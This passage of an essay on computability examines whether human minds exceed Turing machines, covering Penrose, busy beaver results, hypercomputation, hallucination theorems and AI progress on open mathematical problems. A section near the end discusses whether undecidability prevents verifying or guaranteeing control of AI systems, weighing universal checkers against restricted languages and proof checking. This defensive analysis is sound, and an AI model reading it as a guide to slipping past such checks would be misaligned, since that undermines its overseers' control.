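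Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One version uses halting instead of Gödel sentences. Suppose all the methods mathematicians use to show that programs never stop amount to a single program, A. Given a program and an input, A stops exactly when it has established that the program runs forever on that input. As in the halting proof, one can use A to build a program K that, run on its own text, stops exactly when A has established that K runs forever on that text. So if A is never wrong, K runs forever and A cannot establish this. But this reasoning does establish it, so mathematicians' methods go beyond A.

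This version has the same gap, because it works only for someone who knows that A is never wrong. Penrose concluded in 1994 that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find mathematical truths. They could still be using an algorithm that is sound without anyone being able to know it, or one that makes mistakes. Penrose thought both possibilities implausible, but Gödel's theorem doesn't exclude them. The algorithm also needn't look like a list of axioms. Robin Gandy, whose limits on discrete machines came up earlier, points out in *On the Impossibility of Using Analogue Machines to Calculate Non-Computable Functions* (1993) that the fixed program might work like an operating system and develop its methods for doing mathematics by mutation and selection. He adds that this doesn't straightforwardly refute Penrose, but it does make it less likely that anyone could inspect the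 program and see that it was sound.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument meant to close the gap. Suppose I am the formal system F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system formed by adding to F the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system can't prove that sentence, and I have just derived it from the same assumption, so I am not F.

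David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the claim "I know that I am sound", and that it arises even without any assumption about machines. A simplified version of his argument uses the sentence B, "I will never be certain of B". Suppose I am certain that everything I am certain of is true. If I were certain of B, then B would be true, and so I would not be certain of it. Hence I will never be certain of B. But this is what B states, so I have proved B and am now certain of it, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes nothing about programs or formal systems, so it applies to any reasoner who can think about her own beliefs and is certain of her own soundness.

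In 1995, the logician Solomon Feferman corrected several technical errors in Penrose's logic. He also questioned the comparison of mathematicians to formal systems, because mathematicians find proofs by hunches, analogies, and trial and error, while a formal system describes only the finished proofs. He sympathised with Penrose's view that mathematicians don't work mechanically, but did not think that Gödel's theorem could establish it.

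### A prediction given to the person it predicts

A more recent argument avoids Gödel's theorem and uses only Turing machines. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, imagines a man locked in a room with a very fast computer. An experimenter gives him the source code of a program and claims that it predicts exactly how he will respond to any message, including the one she is giving him. He has to reply with a whole number, and he goes free if he proves her wrong. Before replying, he must use his computer to run one computation that gives the same result as the prediction program.

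The person being predicted may not be able to prove the prediction program wrong by running it himself, waiting for its prediction x, and replying x + 1. The program has to simulate him waiting for its output, so it may produce nothing until long after he has given up.

He therefore reasons about the program instead. He would contradict any prediction that reached him in time, so a correct program can't deliver one in time. Its prediction must then be whatever he would say after giving up. He can find that answer by running only the part of the code that models his final decision. If it produces a number, he adds 1 and replies. If it has produced nothing after one second, he immediately replies with any number. Suppose the computer runs ten billion times as fast as he thinks. A decision that takes the computer more than a second would take him more than ten billion seconds, or about 300 years,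 so an immediate reply also proves the model wrong.

Savelyev concludes that a sane person in this position cannot be both computable and sound, where "sound" means that the computation he picks really does give the same result as the prediction program. The assumption that he is sound is much narrower than Penrose's, since it covers only one kind of choice, but it is still false if the man is computable. The shortcut gives the reply of someone who has given up without a result, and the man is no longer in that situation once he has run it and received a number. A correct program would predict x + 1, so he would be mistaken to believe that the shortcut would match it.

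A robot in the same room would make the same mistake if someone programmed it to reason this way. Savelyev defends the man's confidence in his own soundness by citing "the totality of his conscious experience" and the trust that people place in mathematics. But ordinary experience gives nobody practice at outguessing a complete description of himself. Savelyev also notes that Turing had already suggested that one could avoid such arguments by rejecting the assumption that humans are fundamentally consistent.

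### The busy beaver argument

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tried to base the case on something measurable. Their paper, *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), uses Σ(n), Radó's variant of the busy beaver function that counts 1s on the tape instead of steps. Like S(n), it is non-computable. Hertel, who supports the argument, reduces it to two statements:

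- **Computationalism:** every person is a Turing machine, and there is a limit k on how complex such a machine can be.
- **The step assumption:** if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).

People know Σ(1), so by the step assumption they can eventually compute Σ(2), then Σ(3), and so on without end. No Turing machine can do this, so people are not Turing machines. The reasoning is valid, and whether the argument succeeds depends entirely on the step assumption. The abstract calls the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

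When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew four values. They have since found the fifth, so it is now possible to examine how people find the next value. Logicians working on these numbers have often been too pessimistic. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady, who later solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state values. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning five-state machine in 1989, but proving that it was the winner required showing that none of the machines still running would ever stop.

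As Blanchard and colleagues describe, this took an online collaboration that the computer scientist Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous. They cut nearly 17 trillion machines down to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and machines that differ only in instructions they never reach. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one and that the machine can never leave. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.

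All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. In the spring of 2024, an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The proof includes running the enumeration and the deciders, and checking it at first took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop. Volunteers translated it into Lean, another proof checker, in July 2026, partly with the help of an AI system, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

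Hertel had called his own partial progress on the fifth value "a tiny step towards validating" Bringsjord's argument. That progress came from a program that searched for patterns in the machines' tapes, turned them into proofs by induction, and settled 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines still open in his list. A Turing machine can run such a program and check the Coq proof. It could even have found a proof of the value without any ingenuity, by listing all possible proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics until it reached one. This would take impractically long, but the idealised machine has as much time as the idealised person.

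People would therefore surpass machines only by finding values that no fixed set of axioms can settle. The step assumption implies that people can do this. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove the value of S(748), and Blanchard and colleagues report later constructions that lower this to 636 states and, subject to verification, 432. Aaronson conjectures that the standard axioms already can't prove the value of S(20). Once these axioms fail, a mathematician needs stronger axioms and some reason to trust them. Lucas's argument failed on the same problem, since neither a mathematician nor a machine can prove that the new axioms are consistent without assuming something stronger.

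The sixth value may be out of reach long before then. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. That count had fallen from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September, which the wiki's September bulletin attributes largely to greater use of AI solvers. But the remaining machines include some very hard ones, such as Antihydra, which follows a simple rule. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies the number by 3/2 if it is even, or multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result if it is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

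A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. Nobody knows how to prove that it never happens, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle since the 1930s. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth busy beaver value, but they acknowledge that earlier predictions of this kind were wrong, and theirs may well be too. Still, past successes give no reason to believe that people can take every step from one value to the next, and the step assumption requires infinitely many. Aaronson lists as an open problem how many extra bits of information a program would need for each step. The step assumption amounts to the claim that people can supply the missing bits for every n, which no single program can do.

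The word "eventually" in the step assumption also needs care, because computing a function in the ordinary sense requires giving an answer and stopping. A program can run all the five-state machines side by side and record the longest run that has ended so far. At some point the record will reach the right value and never change again, but nothing in the program signals that this has happened. People were in the same position with S(5) from 1989, when they had the right number, until 2024, when they had a proof. If being right in the end were enough, both people and machines could "compute" the busy beaver function.

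Bringsjord had also argued, with Konstantine Arkoudas in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), that people are not Turing machines because a person could possibly solve the halting problem and no Turing machine could. They held that this is logically possible for a person because one can imagine someone carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time. But one can equally imagine a computer that works ever faster, as in the earlier example of hypercomputation, and that wouldn't show that the computer on someone's desk can do more than a Turing machine. Being able to imagine a person with an extra power is likewise weak evidence about what actual people are.

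### Non-computable physics

Penrose thinks that physical events in the brain cause what people say and write. If he is right that mathematical understanding is non-computable, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable too. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't obviously provide one. The quantum computer that David Deutsch described in 1985 can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary computer, but as Gandy notes, it can't solve undecidable ones.

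Penrose therefore looks to a future theory of quantum gravity for a non-computable process. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum gravity has effects in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons. He models such a process on the growth of quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form ordered patterns that never repeat. He suggests that many patterns of growth exist at once in a quantum superposition, and that gravity leaves only the ones that can grow large.

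Gandy examined this idea mathematically. Suppose that only certain patterns can grow forever and that none of them is computable. A very large structure would then begin the same way as one of these endless patterns. To read values of a non-computable function from the structure, one would have to know how large it must be before, say, its first hundred parts are reliable, and no algorithm gives that size in general. Gandy concluded that the physical theory would need non-computability built into its laws from the start. Physicists do not yet have such a theory, so they have no independent reason to think that the brain uses one.

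Another proposal relies on quantities that vary continuously. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real number. The networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute if their weights are fractions, but with arbitrary real weights they can compute any function on finite strings of symbols, given enough time. They do this by storing the function's values in the digits of a weight. For example, the nth binary digit of a weight between 0 and 1 can be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network can then compute the halting function by extracting the digits one by one.

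Such a network looks up answers already stored in its weight, and nobody could set the weight without knowing those answers first. Reading the thousandth binary digit also requires the weight to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰¹. The diameter of the observable universe is about 10⁶² times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to break down. Measuring that diameter to the nearest Planck length would give only about 205 binary digits.

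Gandy makes a more general case against analogue machines of this kind. One of his examples is a smooth electric current that a computer could calculate to any accuracy, but whose rate of change is non-computable. The rate of change has a tiny blip at time 1/2ʲ if and only if program j halts. One could try to find out whether program j halts by measuring the rate of change at that time, but the width of the blip shrinks exponentially with the time the program takes to halt. To rule out a blip too narrow to detect, one needs an upper limit on how long a program like j can run before halting. No algorithm provides such a limit, just as none computes the busy beaver function.

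On this basis Gandy claims that nobody can design an analogue machine that correctly answers all the halting questions up to some number J without already knowing a time limit for them. Someone who knew the limit could settle the questions with an ordinary computer. Amplifying the signal doesn't help, because the designer would have to know how much amplification is enough. Gandy offers this as a challenge to inventors rather than a theorem, because he didn't want to restrict what counts as an analogue machine.

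His claim concerns what people can design, but nobody designed the brain, and evolution might have arrived at the right weights by luck. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen largely ruled this out in 1998 by proving that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce a broad class of analogue computers, including neural networks, to the power of finite state machines. Noise blurs nearby values together, so only finitely many can be reliably told apart. Real neurons are very noisy, so if this result applies to the brain, precise weights can't take it beyond Turing machines. The theorem covers noisy systems with bounded memory. A noisy device with an unlimited supply of paper to write on could do more than a finite state machine, but it would then be working as a Turing machine does.

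Some solutions of general relativity allow a different kind of hypercomputation, as in the black-hole proposal by Németi and colleagues. Whether or not the proposal would work, it doesn't bear on the human limit premise. It uses an ordinary computer and gets its extra computing power from the shape of spacetime, so a robot could replace the human observer. Nothing suggests that human brains contain spacetime of this kind.

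### Random behaviour

One easy way to produce a non-computable function is to toss a fair coin forever, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The resulting function from whole numbers to 0 and 1 is non-computable with probability one, because all the sequences that programs produce fit in one numbered list, and the probability that endless coin tosses match any particular sequence is zero. If brains contain genuine randomness, then an idealised person who lived forever would almost certainly behave in a non-computable way.

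This doesn't give humans an advantage, because a computer connected to a Geiger counter can do the same. The ability is also limited, since neither can compute a non-computable function that someone has chosen in advance. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a Turing machine with access to fair coin tosses can't reliably list any set of numbers that an ordinary Turing machine can't list. Such a machine therefore still can't compute the halting function.

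The theorem depends on the coin's bias being computable. If the digits of the probability of heads encoded the halting function, a machine could estimate them by tossing the coin many times. But the number of tosses needed roughly quadruples with each additional digit, and the coin's bias would have to stay exactly the same throughout. This scheme is another version of the infinitely precise weight and has the same weakness.

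For a system that behaves partly at random, the more useful question is whether a program can calculate the probabilities of its actions. Savelyev observes that physical laws could fix these probabilities without making them computable, since a law can determine a result that no algorithm can find. This is logically correct, so establishing the human limit premise requires knowing what the laws are like, not just that brains obey them.

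### Evidence from behaviour

Suppose a person correctly answers a million questions about whether programs halt. This wouldn't show that she computes the halting function, because a program containing a table of the million answers would do as well. The same holds for any finite record of behaviour. Her most impressive "never halts" answers would also be hard to confirm, because they would be the ones nobody has a proof for.

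A long record of correct answers could count as evidence that a person computes a non-computable function. If she kept answering questions that no known method could settle, and mathematicians later confirmed her answers, people would reasonably look for an unusual explanation. Hypercomputation would be one possibility, but a less exotic one is that she had a powerful method of proof she hadn't disclosed. People couldn't tell which explanation was right from the record alone, but they might be able to with a well-tested physical theory of how her brain produced the answers.

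Observation can't settle whether humans compute any non-computable function, because every finite record of human behaviour fits both some computable function and some non-computable one. Humans probably don't compute any, since no known human achievement requires it, attempted proofs that they do assume a kind of self-knowledge people don't seem to have, and known physics offers no plausible way for the brain to exceed a Turing machine. This conclusion is less certain than the halting theorem, which has been proved.

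If Penrose is right that certain structures in neurons grow in a non-computable way, the premise is false and no program on a digital computer could reproduce everything the brain does. But Gandy points out that such a theory would also allow analogue machines to produce non-computable functions, and laboratories already grow living neurons on electronic chips. The failure of the premise would be an objection to every possible machine only if the mind is not a mechanism of any kind, as Lucas believed.

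## How undecidable problems affect what humans and machines can do

Non-computable functions are relevant to what machines can achieve even if humans compute none of them, because undecidable problems come up in ordinary work. Programmers want to know whether a program will stop and whether it will meet its specification, and mathematicians want to know whether a statement has a proof. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it has a proof. The programmers' questions are undecidable too. People and machines still settle particular cases of all these problems every day.

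### Solvers that sometimes give no answer

No program can answer every halting question correctly, but a program can avoid wrong answers by returning "don't know" for some questions. Such a partial solver returns "halts" or "never halts" only when that answer is correct. A crude one runs the given program for a million steps, then returns "halts" if it has stopped and "don't know" otherwise.

Termination provers do much better because they analyze a program instead of running it. Euclid's method, for example, finds the largest number that divides both a and b. As long as b isn't 0, the method replaces a with b, and b with the remainder from dividing a by b. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and stops with the answer 6.

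To prove that this program always stops, a termination prover looks for a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and never drops below zero. Here b is one, because the remainder from dividing by b is always smaller than b. A whole number can't shrink forever without going below zero, so the program stops. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of test runs could do.

One way to prove that a program stops is to find a quantity that keeps shrinking as it runs. Nobody has found such a quantity for a program that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops from every positive whole number. It remains unproven, so a termination prover has to return "don't know" for this program, and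 mathematicians can't settle the question either.

Every partial solver has some case it cannot decide, and a variant of the halting proof produces one. Let P be a partial solver that always returns "halts", "never halts" or "don't know". Program D runs P on D's own text, loops forever if P returns "halts", and stops if P returns anything else. "Halts" would be wrong because D would then loop, and "never halts" would be wrong because D would then stop. P must therefore return "don't know", and D stops.

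Anyone who knows that P is never wrong can therefore see that D stops. Adding this answer to P gives a second solver that is right wherever P is right and also settles a case that P leaves open. The second solver has its own D, which a third solver could settle, and so on without end. The halting theorem rules out a solver that answers everything, but it also implies that every partial solver can be improved, so it doesn't set a level of performance that solvers can't exceed.

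Two solvers can therefore differ enormously in capability even though neither computes the halting function. A good termination prover is useful to a programmer in a way the crude solver mostly isn't. Theorem provers can differ in the same way. A program that lists all possible proofs would eventually prove everything a mathematician could prove from the same axioms, but in any realistic amount of time it would prove almost nothing of interest.

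### How common the hard cases are

A problem can be undecidable even if most of its cases are easy. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013, first published in 2006) prove this for a common type of Turing machine, whose tape has a left end but no right end. They give a fast algorithm that decides whether a machine halts when started on a blank tape. The share of n-state machines it works for approaches 100% as n grows.

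The algorithm runs a machine for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the machine halts or moves its head off the left end of the tape before it repeats a state. Hamkins and Miasnikov count moving off the end as not halting because the machine stops without reaching the halt state.

The first step in proving that the algorithm nearly always gives an answer is to show that a machine with very many states rarely repeats a state in its first steps. Whenever a machine enters a new state, its move there is independent of its earlier steps. Across all machines, the head is then equally likely to move left or right, so it behaves like a random walk. George Pólya proved that a random walk starting at the edge eventually goes over it with probability one. Exactly half of all these machines fall off the tape on their first step.

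The typical machine is therefore easy to settle because it does nothing interesting. The result also depends on the type of machine. A tape that is endless in both directions has no edge to fall off, so the proof doesn't work there, and Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the result still holds. For every type of machine, they can prove only that an algorithm settles some fixed share of cases. About 13.5% of large machines have no instruction that leads to the halt state, so they obviously never halt. (A machine has 2n instructions, each of which avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), and (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ approaches 1/e².)

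*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if its undecidable part falls within a negligible share of the cases. The size of that share depends on how one counts the cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that most strings are not valid C++ programs, so if each invalid string counted as a program that does nothing, almost every program would be trivial. One can also make the hard cases of any problem rare by adding enough easy cases among them, but this doesn't make the hard cases easier to solve.

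The programs people write are far from random, so we can learn little about them from percentages of all possible programs. The theorem does show that a problem can be undecidable and still be answerable in most cases.

### Evidence from mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a better sample, because people picked them for their interest and have already tried to solve them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a test of five AI models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones as both significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof that the proof checker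 Lean accepted.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, finding a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five. It solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

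A model combined with a proof checker is a partial solver. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so every answer it accepts is correct unless the checker has a bug or the problem was misstated. In Epoch AI's test of 68 problems, one such solver answered two and four answered none, although none of the five can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The difference is small, and results varied between attempts. The scores may also understate what the models can discover, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. An earlier AI-generated solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

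Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that the open problems AI had already solved did not amount to a systematic study of its abilities. Testing on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget shows the failures as well as the successes. Newer results are more impressive but lack that control. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two.

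On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Anthropic's model Claude with the crucial steps. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He replaced a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

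The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Like Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if a certain machine never halts. The proof therefore settles one instance of the halting problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years.

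Since Alpöge steered the work, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) also objects that a real proof gives people insight and understanding, and that this one doesn't. This matters for the target premise because mathematicians explain results as well as establish them, so a machine that matched them would have to do both. But the difficulty of explaining a proof has nothing to do with undecidability. Settling any number of conjectures doesn't amount to computing a non-computable function, and machines evidently don't need to compute one to answer questions that people had long been unable to answer.

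### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to argue that no model can avoid this entirely. They represent the correct answers to all possible questions as a function f and count any answer that differs from f's value as a hallucination. Their argument uses diagonalization, like the proof that there are more functions than programs.

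1. Take a list of language models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on that some program can generate, and suppose that each model always gives an answer.
2. List all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
3. Let f(s₁) be h₁'s answer to s₁ with an extra letter at the end, let f(s₂) be h₂'s answer to s₂ with an extra letter, and so on.
4. Each model on the list is then wrong about at least one question, since h₁ is wrong about s₁, h₂ about s₂, and so on.

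A small change to the definition of f makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let f(sₙ) be an answer that none of the first n models gives to sₙ. For example, h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later question.

The function f is computable, so the theorem isn't about non-computable functions. To find f(sₙ), a program generates the first n models, runs them on sₙ, and picks an answer that none of them gave. This program gets every question right, so it can't be one of the models on the list. The theorem shows that for any such list, there is a possible set of correct answers that every model on it would sometimes get wrong.

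In the construction, the correct answers depend on what the models say, unlike the correct answers to most real questions. The product of 12 and 13 is 156 whatever a model answers, and a simple program can multiply correctly every time. A few questions, such as "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", do have correct answers that depend on the reply. No person or machine that has to reply "yes" or "no" can get that question right.

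The same construction works on humans. Suppose a woman's answers are a computable function of the questions she hears. Adding a letter to each of her answers gives another computable function, and if that function defines the correct answers, she is wrong about everything. One could put everyone who has ever lived on the list and conclude that human error is inevitable too, but this construction doesn't explain the mistakes people actually make.

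Under the definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever f has some other value. In the ordinary sense, someone who admits ignorance isn't hallucinating. A program that multiplies numbers and answers "I don't know" to every other question never says anything false, though it isn't very useful. In practice, it is difficult to build a model that answers many questions and also recognises when it doesn't know.

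Suzuki and colleagues (2025) replied, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, suppose only one in a million questions people ask is longer than 10,000 characters. There are finitely many shorter questions, so a table could in principle hold the correct answer to each. A model that used this table and produced nonsense for every longer question would be wrong about infinitely many questions but make only one mistake per million questions asked.

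No one could build such a table, but Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can also make hallucinations as improbable as one likes, given enough data of good enough quality. Their result is compatible with the earlier theorem because Xu and colleagues fix the models first and then choose the correct answers so that those models fail, whereas Suzuki and colleagues fix the correct answers and the frequency of each question before training a model. This is closer to how people develop and use language models. The result shows that computability theory can't explain why current models hallucinate as often as they do, though it doesn't show that they rarely hallucinate.

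### Verifying what a program will do

Undecidability also limits what people can guarantee about AI systems. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain dangerous command. Given any program p and input x, one can write a new program that runs p on x in isolation, discards the output, and then sends the command. The new program sends the command if and only if p halts on x. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

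Rice's theorem, which Schlereth misapplied in his argument against AGI, extends undecidability to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. No single method can therefore correctly verify the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines, or about a limited run, such as whether it stops within a hundred steps on a given input. Anyone can answer those by counting the lines or running the program for a hundred steps.

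The theorem also doesn't prevent people from verifying a particular program. Two of the tools that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, are examples. According to the Lean community blog, each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that people can't guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because being able to do so would also let them solve the halting problem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Fox also thinks proofs may well be possible for certain systems and requirements, such as people being able to switch the system off. But certainty would be very hard to achieve, because it requires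 a mathematical proof based on exact descriptions of both the system and the requirement.

The halting problem directly rules out a universal checker for dangerous commands, and Fox's reply doesn't change that. But engineers don't need one, because they choose which programs to run. They can write a system in a restricted language in which every loop has a preset limit, so that every program stops. They can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, which they can check, that it meets a stated requirement. This policy will reject some harmless programs, but it never lets through one that breaks the requirement.

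Today's language models are hard to verify mainly for reasons other than undecidability. A model with fixed limits on input and output length has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could check its response to each. In practice there are far too many to check, and nobody knows how to define "harmless" precisely enough for a proof. If the model can also use tools and unlimited storage, questions about its long-term behaviour can become undecidable in general, though people may still be able to answer them for a particular system.

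People are no easier to verify. An employer can't prove that a new accountant will never steal, so companies rely on references, audits and limited access to accounts. They can use similar precautions with machines. These precautions may not be enough for a machine much more capable than its supervisors, but that would be because of the machine's capability, not Rice's theorem.

### Plans with a non-computable step

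Undecidability also comes up in arguments about whether an AI could carry out complicated plans. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, discusses the claim that if one step of a plan is incomputable, the whole plan is too. The post replies that such theorems are mainly about fully general solutions, whereas a plan involves a particular case. A planner may be able to exploit some regularity in that case, settle for an approximation, or avoid the problem.

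The reply is right about ordinary plans, because a step carried out once requires answering only a single question, and a single question is never non-computable. A step can be non-computable only if it has to work for infinitely many possible cases. For example, a company that rents out computers might plan to tell every customer in advance whether their program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for all programs, so this plan contains a non-computable step.

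Even so, the company's business doesn't depend on that step. If customers pay by the hour, the company only needs to know whether a program finishes within the time its owner has paid for, and it can find out by running the program. The company has replaced an undecidable question with a decidable one that serves the same purpose, as engineers routinely do when they set time limits.

A commenter on the post objects that approximations introduce uncertainty, which accumulates from step to step. If a plan has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 36% of the time. People deal with this problem in their own plans by checking the result of each step and changing the rest of the plan if necessary, and a machine can do the same.

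The commenter also calls the world "a chaotic incomputable system" because nobody can be sure how other people will react to a plan. But a system can be chaotic and still computable. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow quickly, so forecasts soon become unreliable even if a computer can solve the equations to any accuracy. This limits how far ahead anyone can plan, but as in weather forecasting, better measurements and frequent updates still make some forecasters much better than others.

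## Whether a human skill can be described as a function

A non-computable function is still a function. The halting function, for instance, has exactly one value for each program, even though no algorithm can compute all of them. Some critics of AGI raise a different objection, that no function describes certain skills, such as improvising with a tool, so the question of computability does not arise. If they are right, the function premise of the parity argument is false.

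A skill is functionalisable if some function maps what the agent has sensed to what it does. Few people doubt this about narrow tasks. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, accepts that a neural network can map a photograph to "face" or "no face", but considers it unproven that every human intellectual skill is computable in this way. His doubt combines the question of whether every skill has a function with the question of whether a program can compute it. Critics can argue that no such function exists because a situation often allows several good actions, because what people do depends on their past, or because nobody can list in advance the situations people will meet.

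### When several actions are acceptable

A sentence usually has several good translations. "Good translation of" therefore pairs one input with many outputs, which makes it a relation rather than a function. There are two simple ways to turn this relation into a function.

One way to describe translation as a function is to treat the whole set of acceptable outputs as a single value. For the French sentence "Il pleut", the set might contain "It's raining", "It is raining" and "Rain is falling". Each sentence x has exactly one such set, so a function F can map x to its set F(x). A translator only has to produce one member of F(x), so a second function f can give an acceptable translation every time by picking, for example, the shortest member, with ties settled alphabetically.

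Producing one acceptable output can be much easier than identifying all of them. Suppose a task takes a program as input, and the answer 0 is always acceptable, while the answer 1 is acceptable only if the program eventually stops. Listing every acceptable answer would require solving the halting problem, but a program that always answers 0 never makes a mistake. Conversely, if a program can check whether any given output is acceptable, and every input has at least one acceptable output, a program can find one by trying all outputs in order of length. This search always succeeds, though it may take impractically long.

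The other way is to use probabilities. Suppose a woman greets a colleague with "Hello" six times in ten, "Hi" three times in ten, and a nod the rest of the time. Her greeting is not a function of his arrival, but the probabilities of the three greetings, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are. Turing's digital computer, which chose at random among values near π, worked like this. So do language models, which compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually draw one at random.

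People may disagree about which outputs are acceptable, especially in art. A function can account for this by giving the share of a particular group of judges who would accept each output, though the function then depends on who the judges are. If there is no fact about whether a translation is good, the function F doesn't exist, but then there is also no fact about whether a machine's translation is worse than a person's.

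### When actions depend on the past

A person will answer "What did I just say?" differently on different occasions, so the answer is not a function of the question alone. It can still be a function of the question and everything that came before it.

To make this exact, divide time into short steps. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which includes everything its senses register during that step, and then takes an action aₜ. Its history at that point is

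hₜ = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ

A policy π is a function that assigns an action to every possible history, so that aₜ = π(hₜ). If the policy involves chance, it assigns probabilities to actions instead.

An agent with a memory has a policy in this sense. Let sₜ be its internal state at step t, including everything stored in its brain or memory chips, and let oₜ be what it observes. One rule, g, determines its action, aₜ = g(sₜ, oₜ), and another, u, determines its next state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, oₜ, aₜ). Given the starting state s₁, the first observation and action determine s₂, the next ones determine s₃, and so on. The history therefore determines the present state, which together with the latest observation determines the action. If chance plays a part in either rule, the history determines the probability of each action. Two people with identical experiences may act differently because they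 started in different states, in which case each has her own policy.

A person can learn without any change in the function that maps her history to her actions. The same function can map a history with no French lessons to a blank look and a history with three years of them to a fluent reply. Feedback works the same way. When someone reaches for a cup and her hand drifts to the left, she sees the drift, which becomes part of her history, and her next action corrects the movement. A machine in constant interaction with its surroundings also responds to a history at each step, although some computer scientists argue that such machines go beyond Turing machines.

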